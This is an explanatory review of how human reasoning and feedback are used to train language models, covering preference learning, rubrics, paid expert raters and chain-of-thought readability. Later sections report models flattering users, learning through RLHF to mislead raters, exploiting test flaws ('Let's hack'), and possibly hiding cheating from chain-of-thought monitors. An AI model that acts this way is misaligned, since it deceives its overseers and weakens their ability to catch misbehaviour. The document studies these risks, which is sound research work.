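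In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared 1,346 think-aloud transcripts with about 192,000 traces from 18 models and found that people and models reasoned differently. When people were getting a problem wrong, their speech became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know, while models' wrong traces stayed highly coherent. Successful reasoners, both people and models, first worked out what the problem involved, but models usually started building a solution before doing this. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on the transcripts, but they did prompt models to follow the order of steps found in successful traces. On loosely defined problems, this raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 points, though weaker models got worse.

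A fair test would need real speech, because language models imitate it poorly. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared students' remarks during tutoring exercises with remarks that models generated for the same moments, and its subtitle describes the models as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident". Using a model to tidy up real transcripts would probably make them more coherent, verbose and confident too.

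Suitable data for a first test may already exist. Chandra and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a target that varies. Their models couldn't solve any of the puzzles without examples or training, and solved between 34% and 38% after training on right machine traces. They had no human solutions to compare, but Wurgaft and colleagues have already recorded people thinking aloud during the Game of 24. Researchers could separate the search from the wording by training on four versions of the data:

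| | In a person's words | In a model's words |
|---|---|---|
| A person's search | Original transcript | Transcript reworded step by step |
| A model's search | Trace reworded as speech | Original trace |

If unfamiliar wording is the problem, the versions in a model's words should do better whether a person or a model did the searching. If people's searches are less instructive than a model's, the versions based on them should do worse in either wording. Adding solutions that the same players wrote afterwards would show how much is lost by writing from memory.

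The four versions would need similar numbers of examples of similar length, which is difficult when a three-minute transcript is a few hundred words long and a machine trace can run to thousands. Each would also need its own learning rate. The human versions should keep the failed attempts, since wrong machine traces were nearly as useful as right ones.

The researchers would have to train many copies of each model. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times and changed only the random seed, the scores ranged over 7.7 points, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 4.4. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, they calculate that a study needs about

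$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs for each dataset. That comes to about 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. Three runs give only a loose estimate of the noise, and other models may be steadier. Still, the differences between Du and colleagues' four human versions, which span less than 2 points, are probably too small to mean anything. The 14-point lead of the machine traces is much harder to put down to chance.

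Number puzzles would also leave out much of what people might be able to teach models. Du et al., Chandra et al. and Mendes et al. worked mainly on mathematics and code, with models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Models already have plenty of machine-written reasoning to learn from in those subjects. Human thinking may be more useful in a medical consultation or a dispute between neighbours, but such problems have no answer key, so someone would have to judge whether the model had improved.

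## What can human judgements teach where answers cannot be checked?

When a problem has no answer key, a developer has to ask people how good a model's answers are. People can give anything from a choice between two answers to a written list of everything a good answer should contain.

### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a man asks a model for a letter to a neighbour whose dog barks at night. Letter A is friendly and suggests a talk on Saturday. Letter B lists the dates and times of the barking and threatens to complain to the council. A rater picks A. The Bradley–Terry formula, described earlier, converts the difference between the two letters' scores into the chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring one. That chance is 73% for a difference of one point, 88% for two and 95% for three.

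A reward model learns its scores from many such choices by reducing a loss, $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If A leads by one point, its probability is 0.73. If the rater then picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap in proportion to $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. An unexpected choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one, whether the rater noticed something subtle or clicked the wrong button.

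The formula puts every answer on a single scale, so a reward model can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scale also has no natural zero. A rater who thinks both answers are hopeless still has to pick one, and the model learns only that it was the better of the two.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It takes an answer's score from the language model itself:

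$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a reference copy from before training assigns to it, and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training has made letter A four times as likely as before and letter B half as likely. The difference in scores is $0.5 \times \ln 8$, or about 1.04, which corresponds to a 74% probability that the rater prefers letter A.

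### Marking each step

Labelling each step of an answer shows where it went wrong, which a choice between two answers doesn't. Researchers first tested step labels in mathematics, where they could compare them with a check on the final answer.

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used the school math problems in GSM8K. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and, for safety reasons, how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step, which checking the answer would miss. Training on answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on steps, and needed fewer labels. But getting the steps right required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. The best combination cut wrong answers from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and flawed reasoning behind right answers from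 14.0% to 3.4%.

At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels on harder problems. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The researchers preferred to show them convincing wrong solutions, since a label on an obvious error teaches a reward model little. They then had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and compared ways of picking one:

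| How the solution was picked | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Reward model trained on step labels | 78.2% |

The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the gap in their performance may not be due to the step labels alone.

The step-trained model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was right. This rule gives a low score to a solution that contains a mistake, even if the solver corrects it. The spoken report on the car problem has five steps. If the model gave 0.1 to "the average is 45" and 0.98 to each of the others, the product would be 0.09, although the speaker corrected the mistake at once and reached 40. Five steps rated 0.98 would score 0.90. A developer who wants a model to learn from false starts would need a different rule.

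Human step labels were too expensive to remain the main source for long. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods that *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews, replaces the human marker by having the model finish a partial solution many times and using the share of endings that reach the right answer as the label. If seven of eight continuations from "two hours out, one hour back" end in 40, that step gets 0.875. This measures how often the model succeeds from that step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. The method also requires a known answer, so it can't help with the letter to the neighbour. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language.

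Learned step judges have had mixed success. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard datasets and do worse than general models prompted to act as critics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a learned judge brings back the problems that checkable rewards removed: a model in training can exploit the judge's mistakes, and nobody can see why the judge gave a particular score.

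For proofs, some developers have gone back to having experts judge the whole work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), mathematicians scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had small errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. Reinforcement learning then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. DeepSeek found that a verifier could predict the right score while inventing faults, so it trained another model to check the list. Rewarding only the final answer has the same problem, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

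### Writing the criteria down

The mathematicians had written instructions, called a rubric, that defined each score. Rubrics can be much more detailed. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a grading model a separate marking scheme for each problem, with points out of seven, checkpoints, deductions, and a warning not to require the same approach as the reference solution.

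The same idea works for tasks with no reference solution. An experienced mediator might write this rubric for the letter about the dog:

| Criterion | Points | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dates and times of the barking | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Proposes a specific next step | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Has a tone that the neighbour could accept | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Threatens official action in a first letter | −4 | 0 | −4 |
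| **Share of the 8 available points** | | **63%** | **25%** |

A language model marks each line, and a program adds up the points. Developers can then use the total as the reward in the same kind of reinforcement learning they use for mathematics. Unlike a simple preference for A, the marks also show that the best letter would combine A's tone with B's dates.

The most prominent public example in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for which 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI released HealthBench as a test, but other researchers have trained models on rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, reported that training on itemised criteria beat training on a single overall grade by up to about 30% on medical questions. Language models wrote those criteria using expert-guided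 reference answers. Scale sells training data, so its result needs more independent confirmation than it has had.

A rubric can reward only what its writer thought of. The mediator's rubric doesn't mention humour, though a joke about the dog might help settle the quarrel more than a list of dates would. A model trained heavily on the rubric would also learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. The grader is itself a language model, and may give full marks for tone to any letter that opens with "I hope you're well".

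### What laboratories pay for

The shift to rubrics has changed the work people do for AI developers. *You Could Be Next*, a report by The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains why. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were often too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer could test the code. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have tried to create one by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

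The report follows Katya, a writer who had lost her work in content marketing to AI. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, put her on a project with several hundred others. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then an exhaustive list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was training, and the client cancelled the project within days.

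Advertised pay varies widely:

- Civil rights attorneys could earn up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, according to Bloomberg figures that PYMNTS repeats in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).
- Mercor more typically offers lawyers $60 to $150 and doctors $110 to $250, as Dagens PS found in its advertisements for *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.
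- Poets can earn up to $150, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried.
- The average AI trainer in the United States earns about $31, by Mercor's own compilation of salary data.

At Mercor's reported average of $111 an hour, a rubric that takes three hours costs $333 before anyone reviews it. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as buyers.

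Paying experts for their judgements doesn't guarantee that the judgements are their own. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to criticise the AI's work, and Mint reports that the company has caught some of them doing it. A rubric written with AI would mostly contain another model's criteria for good work.

### Recording what users thought of the answer

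Professionals can describe what makes an answer good in general, but only the person who asked knows whether a particular answer was what they needed, and they often don't say. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to write down what they were thinking while they used a chatbot.

Each participant chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each. They talked to one of 20 models without knowing which. They could write notes, hidden from the chatbot, on why they had sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The released dataset has 2,155 conversations and 10,174 of these notes (the conference abstract gives slightly higher counts).

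One user wrote that they were flying to Brazil for a conference and asked what to prepare. They asked because they rarely travelled abroad and were afraid of forgetting something, but did not say so. The reply listed passports, tickets and currency. The user thought it was a helpful start but generic and cluttered, and that it ignored the conference. Their next message asked only for a checklist divided into stages, so a developer reading only the transcript would not learn that the user thought the reply had ignored the conference.

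Users' messages often seem to leave out much of what they are thinking. A language model rated how fully each message expressed the thoughts around it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Messages averaged 3.22 for the reasons behind them and 2.00 for the user's reaction to the previous reply. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't reliably work out the missing thoughts. Their guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions on a similar scale. When the researchers gave the models the thoughts and asked them to predict the user's next message, the average similarity to the real message rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. That test used only thoughts that a model had rated as informative.

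For training, Jin and colleagues selected reactions in which users were dissatisfied with a reply's content, presentation or scope, and dropped any shorter than six words. GPT-5.4 was given the conversation, the disappointing reply and the user's thought, and wrote a better reply. The researchers paired each new reply with the original, marking the new one as preferred and the original as rejected. They then used DPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,000 of these pairs.

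The researchers built two comparison sets without using the thoughts, one from the same conversations and the other from WildChat, an older public collection. For both, GPT-5.4 looked for dissatisfaction in the user's next message and rewrote the reply to make that message unnecessary. The win rates come from Arena-Hard, a test in which GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with a baseline model's. The last column corrects for style, since judges tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers.

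| Training | Pairs | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 24.6% | 22.5% |
| Messages from WildChat | 1,000 | 41.8% | 41.5% |
| Messages from ThoughtTrace | 450 | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| Thoughts from ThoughtTrace | 1,000 | 47.9% | 48.1% |

The model trained on thoughts did best, but training on messages alone raised the win rate from 24.6% to 44.0%, and adding thoughts raised it only another 3.9 points. Much of the gain in each case may come from GPT-5.4, a far stronger model whose writing the small model was learning to prefer. The paper doesn't include a comparison with rewrites made without user feedback, which would have shown how much.

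The thoughts also produced more than twice as many pairs from the same conversations. Jin and colleagues reasonably count this as an advantage, since people had often been unhappy without saying so. But without a training run on only 450 thought-based pairs, we can't tell whether the thoughts helped because each one taught the model more than a message would have, or because there were more of them. GPT-4o judged the results on a standard set of prompts, so the experiment also doesn't show that the people who wrote the thoughts would like the new model better.

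The reactions are probably more trustworthy records of thinking than the reasons. Writing a reaction straight after reading a reply is close to what Ericsson and Simon recommended, while asking people "why did you send this?" invites the kind of explanation that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. The training used only the reactions. The researchers acknowledge that having to write a reaction may sharpen it, and that people can report only what they are aware of.

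### Building human bias into the training

*ThoughtTrace* collects what particular people thought. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) instead builds a general theory of human perception into the training objective, without collecting new data from people.

They start from a practical puzzle. Training works better when the model keeps writing fresh answers for scoring (online training) than when it learns from a fixed collection (offline training), but it is much slower. Their explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. A standard formula for the distortion is

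$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\left(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $a$ is the real chance of doing at least that well and $\gamma$ is below 1 for most people. With $\gamma = 0.61$, a typical value for gains of money, a 5% chance feels like 13% and a 90% chance feels like 71%.

Liu and colleagues argue that a model's usefulness depends on how likely its outputs seem to people, and that newly generated answers match this perceived distribution better than old ones do. Engineers introduced clipping, which limits how far an update can move the model in methods like DeepSeek-R1's, only to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues prove that it is also a special case of sampling that reflects how people distort probabilities.

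Their method makes two changes to an existing objective such as DPO:

1. Every few steps, training replaces the reference copy with the model as it stood one step earlier, so that the standard of comparison moves with the model.
2. Before computing the loss, it limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token. In most experiments, the limits were 0.22 and 4.48. If a token has become eight times as likely as in the reference copy, the ratio counts as 4.48, and the token stops influencing the update.

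Llama3-8B-Instruct was 1.3 to 1.6 times as likely to beat a stronger model on open-ended instructions after online training as after offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training and, in one comparison, ran more than six times as fast. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that the win rate rose from just over 15% to roughly 25%. On mathematics, a small model that drew new samples one sixty-fourth as often reached 59.3%, the same as with standard online training.

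These results support the method more strongly than the psychology behind it. No people took part in the experiments. A reward model scored the training answers and GPT-4.1 judged the outcome. Liu and colleagues assumed that people misjudge the likelihood of text in the same way as they misjudge gambles. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, and that measuring it would be intractable because there are so many possible outputs. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy, and ordinary optimisation could plausibly explain why that helped. The method also worked in mathematics, where human perception has no bearing on whether an answer is right. They suggest that perception may still matter there because the reasoning is in human language, but this argument seems weak.

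### Flattery

All of these methods depend on someone's opinion of an answer, and people tend to think well of answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. If the man with the noisy neighbour says the owner makes the dog bark on purpose, a model that agrees will probably get the better rating.

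Reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a consistent one. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A reward model trained on these ratings will learn to score the agreeable answer higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2 points. Although raters prefer the blunter answer in 45% of comparisons, reinforcement learning favours the answer with the higher score, which is the agreeable one every time.

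Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it.

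*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) showed that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't know it's wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether standard training on human preferences makes this worse. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 on programming problems. The model had learned to write more convincing arguments and programs whose faults were harder to find. It did this without being asked to mislead anyone, because wrong answers that looked right scored as well as correct ones.

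The time limit made the raters' job harder than an expert's usually is, but experts are reaching their limits too. For HealthBench, OpenAI asked physicians to improve its models' replies. They could improve replies from the September 2024 models, but not from the April 2025 models. Dagens PS describes a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems for the data company Surge AI. He writes questions that he is sure no model will solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT solves them in half an hour.

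He may still be able to check the answer. Following a proof is usually easier than finding one, which is why DeepSeek could still use experts to score proofs. With the letter to the neighbour, though, an adviser who couldn't have written a better letter may not recognise one either.

### Raters who disagree

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, any two of its raters agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every comparison were equally hard, and each rater picked the better answer with probability $p$, the chance of agreement would be

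$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$. On this reading, about one judgement in six was a mistake, and a developer could remove most of the noise by asking more people.

But disagreement isn't always a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that most disagreements between raters came from things like an unclear request or different tastes in style. Suppose 73% of people always want a short letter and 27% always want a long one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the short letter a lead of one point, the same as it would if everyone mildly preferred short letters. A model trained on that score will write short letters for everybody, and asking more raters will only make the score more precise. The thoughts in *ThoughtTrace* could help, because a developer can see from a thought like "way too detailed" which group a user belongs to.

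### Can raters get help?

One way to catch errors that people miss is to have AI point them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Raters preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The model also reported faults that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, while catching about as many real ones.

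For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in a model's answers with help from an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much, including when it was wrong, if it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and the relevant evidence. The best overall results came from combining human and AI ratings, with the AI's confidence determining which to use. This leaves people with the cases where the AI's confidence is low, so it offers little protection when the AI is confident but wrong.

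The other answer is to ask narrower questions. A rater who can't say which of two medical replies is better may still know whether one of them told a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. Rubrics and step labels both rely on this. But somebody still has to choose the questions and decide how much each one counts. Anyone can check whether the letter to the neighbour gives the dates of the barking, but deciding whether dates are worth three points or would only make the neighbour angrier takes a judgement about people. The surest way to test that judgement would be to send a lot of letters and see which dog owners came round to talk.

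## Does human-like training keep a model's reasoning readable?

When nobody can check a model's answer, people can still check the reasoning behind it if the model's reasoning trace has two separate properties. The trace must be readable, meaning a person can follow it, and faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer.

Suppose a model solves the car problem with the memorised formula $2ab/(a+b)$, then writes out the algebra with a road of length $d$. Its trace is readable but not faithful. Another model might write "去 d/30, back d/60, 共 d/20, so 40", working out each part from the one before. This trace is faithful but hard to follow for a reader who knows no Chinese. Training on human writing can teach a model to write like a person, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses what it writes. One reader raised this doubt about MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project.

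### Why the reasoning starts out readable

A base model has learned to continue human text, so when it first writes out its reasoning, it uses words much as people do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations call this a "natural language prior" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025).

They also argue that hard problems force a model to write some of its reasoning down. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, networks that pass information up through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token. If a model has 60 layers and a problem needs 600 layers' worth of sequential steps, the model has to write something down at least nine times. The trace must then contain information that the model uses. But the model need not write it in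 a form that people understand, and it may leave other reasoning unwritten.

Rewarding right answers does nothing to preserve the human style. Two attempts with the same final answer get the same weight, whether the model wrote them in plain English or in a mixture of languages. The training objective in *DeepSeek-R1* also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which could keep R1-Zero close to human text. But the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. For most of the 10,400 training steps, the penalty therefore measured drift from a recent version of R1-Zero, not from the base model.

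The lack of pressure also has an advantage. An ordinary chatbot's written reasoning is part of its reply, and developers have trained its replies to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model's trace only has to lead to a good answer, so, as Korbak and colleagues point out, it may contain things that the model would lose reward for putting in the answer, such as a plan to cheat. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A program that reads traces for such signs is called a monitor, and monitorability is how well the traces allow it to catch misbehaviour.

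### How DeepSeek-AI made R1 readable

R1-Zero probably mixed English with Chinese because those were the main languages of its pretraining data. To get R1 to reason more readably, DeepSeek-AI first trained it on starting examples reworded from R1-Zero's traces. It made them in five steps:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of questions.
2. Software kept those with right answers and a readable format, and removed repetitive or mixed-language ones.
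3. People rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. A language model used these as a guide to rewrite the rest, with an instruction to translate the thinking into the language of the question.
5. People checked the results.

DeepSeek-AI wanted R1's reasoning to start with understanding the problem, include checks, and use the first person. This was mainly for commercial reasons, because users find such reasoning more intuitive and engaging. R1 often uses "I", while R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the style may elicit "unwarranted trust" and that it reflects the developer's choices more than any human-like intelligence in the model.

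Rewriting the traces in a conversational style also made them a less faithful record of how R1-Zero had reached its answers, since it had used the original words to reach them. Reasoning in the new style could still become faithful for R1, which went on to practise solving problems that way.

The language reward that DeepSeek-AI used alongside these examples is a simple fraction:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

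DeepSeek-AI added the language reward to the reward for a right answer. A right answer after a trace that is half English and half Chinese scores 1.5, and a wrong answer after perfect English scores 1, so the answer still counts for more. But on easy questions, the model may learn only about language. If all 16 attempts are right, every attempt has the same score without the language reward, and the model learns nothing. If eight of those attempts are entirely in English and eight are 70% in English, adding the language reward gives an average score of 1.85 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The English attempts then get a weight of +1 in training, and the mixed ones get −1.

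The formula measures only one part of readability. A trace of English gibberish would get full marks.

### What did readability cost?

DeepSeek-AI tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had trained on the same starting examples as R1. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. The model did about as well in mathematics with the reward as without it, but slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek-AI plots this loss but doesn't give a number for it.

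The experiment also shows that human-like reasoning learned at the start of training doesn't last by itself. The model had learned from readable examples, but reinforcement learning still made its language less consistent until DeepSeek-AI rewarded consistency directly.

R1's scores at different stages might seem to give a better estimate of the cost:

| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after starting examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
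|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The second model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so its fall from 77.9% to 59.0% on AIME can't be attributed to readable reasoning alone. DeepSeek-AI attributes the fall to the small number of starting examples. The final R1 did better than R1-Zero on AIME and programming but was 9.3 points worse on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points worse in science. It had also trained on about 800,000 further examples and on rewards for helpfulness and safety, so the human style could be responsible for all of these differences or none of them. The small experiment is the only direct evidence, and it suggests that making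 reasoning readable lowers performance only slightly.

After the language reward, some of the output was still "chaotic and difficult to read". When DeepSeek-AI collected further examples, it threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

### Do readable traces teach better?

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how well reasoning traces teach a model and how easily people follow them. They used questions about overlapping events. For example, one passage lists ten of a man's jobs and memberships with their dates, and the model has to identify who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University (the History Museum of Armenia).

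The researchers fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on four kinds of reasoning trace. R1 wrote the first kind. GPT-4o-mini rewrote those traces as summaries of less than 100 words to make the second kind, and as explanations of the answer to make the third. A simple program made the fourth kind, which only named the relation between the dates ("during") and quoted the relevant fact.

R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, and the program's traces generally did worst. The researchers then showed each kind of trace to a different group of 25 people, 100 in all. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

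| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It agrees with the facts in the passage | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

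(The paper calls these figures medians, but with 25 people and five examples each, a value such as 3.46 is almost certainly an average.)

So the traces that worked best as training data were the hardest to read. This is good evidence that developers shouldn't choose traces by how clear people find them. It doesn't show that being hard to read makes a trace useful, because R1's traces are also far longer than the program's two-line ones and contain more of the search for an answer, and either difference could explain the result.

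The study is also weak evidence on whether human-like reasoning is readable. No person wrote any of the traces, and the worst-rated ones came from R1, which DeepSeek-AI had already trained to sound conversational. People may have disliked reading pages of "wait" and "alternatively" to find a fact such as where someone worked. They still rated R1's traces above the midpoint of the scale for clarity, although they found the task very tiring.

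The raters also could not judge whether the model used the trace, which is the kind of faithfulness that matters for monitoring. Bhambri and colleagues call a trace faithful if it has no gaps and agrees with the passage, and a reader can check both without knowing whether the model used it.

### Readable reasons for the wrong answer

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a longer paper by the same researchers, comes closer to testing this. They trained models on traces that named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong fact, followed by the right answer. For the man at Haigazian University, one model wrote that it needed to use the fact that he had worked for a Royal Air Force college in February 1959. It then correctly answered that he had worked for the History Museum of Armenia. The trace is readable, but the fact in it does not support the answer.

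Training on wrong traces did surprisingly little harm. On these questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on wrong traces, 52.9% after correct ones, and 60.3% after answers alone. But Llama-3.1-8B did better with correct traces (82.0%) than with wrong ones (79.3%), and so did both models tested on a collection of real search queries. Even a correct trace didn't ensure a correct answer. A small model trained on correct traces wrote a correct trace and then a wrong answer on up to about half of the test questions about overlapping events.

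Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the form of the traces and ignored their meaning. This is plausible because the standard loss rewards a model for reproducing the trace and the answer, whether or not the trace supports the answer. A model trained on the explanations given by Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could likewise learn the form of the explanations and ignore their meaning.

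These questions were easy, though. A model can find an employer in a short passage without writing anything down, so it doesn't have to use its trace. The results give more reason to worry about fine-tuning on explanations than about the long traces models write for hard problems.

### Should developers reward readable reasoning?

Some people want developers to reward readable traces because training on answers alone may eventually produce reasoning that nobody can follow. They can point to DeepSeek-AI's 7-billion-parameter model, where a simple reward stopped the reasoning from drifting between languages with little loss of performance. Some of them would also penalise a model for using words in strange ways. Others would train on traces only to give a model good goals, not to make its reasoning easier to read. They would do it sparingly and early, before the model is capable enough to know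 much about its own situation.

Korbak and colleagues see possible benefits in shaping the reasoning itself. This might make a model reason more safely, and would let people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They think a developer could reasonably accept a slightly less monitorable model if it were much better aligned.

The objection is that a reward for readable reasoning depends on the text, which can improve while the reasoning stays the same. If a grader prefers algebra, training will make the model that solves the car problem with a memorised formula write the algebra, but the model can go on using the formula. The trace then scores higher but is less faithful. A grader that penalises any mention of cheating creates a worse problem, because a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

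How serious this is depends on what the developer rewards. A reward for English words doesn't favour one line of reasoning over another, so it gives a model little reason to write a false account. It could still do some harm if the model reasons better in a mixture of languages, and the small drop in programming performance might be a sign of that. A reward for reasoning that looks sensible or safe is much riskier, because it directly affects the content a monitor needs to see.

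DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. But the safety model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, which gave R1 an incentive to keep harmful-looking thoughts out of its reasoning.

Developers can also measure readability without rewarding it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score traces for legibility (whether a person could follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it includes everything a person would need to reach the same answer). The paper advises against training on these scores because measures tend to become less reliable when people make them targets (Goodhart's law). A developer could instead track them during training and go back to an earlier version of the model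 if the scores fall, as Korbak and colleagues suggest. That would be safer than rewarding high scores, though repeatedly picking the version with the best scores applies some of the same pressure.

### Keeping the trace away from the grader

OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading one of the clearest risks to monitorability, because models may learn to write misleading chains of thought. It also discloses that graders could read the chains of thought in some of the training for recent models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability as a result. The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

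Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought.

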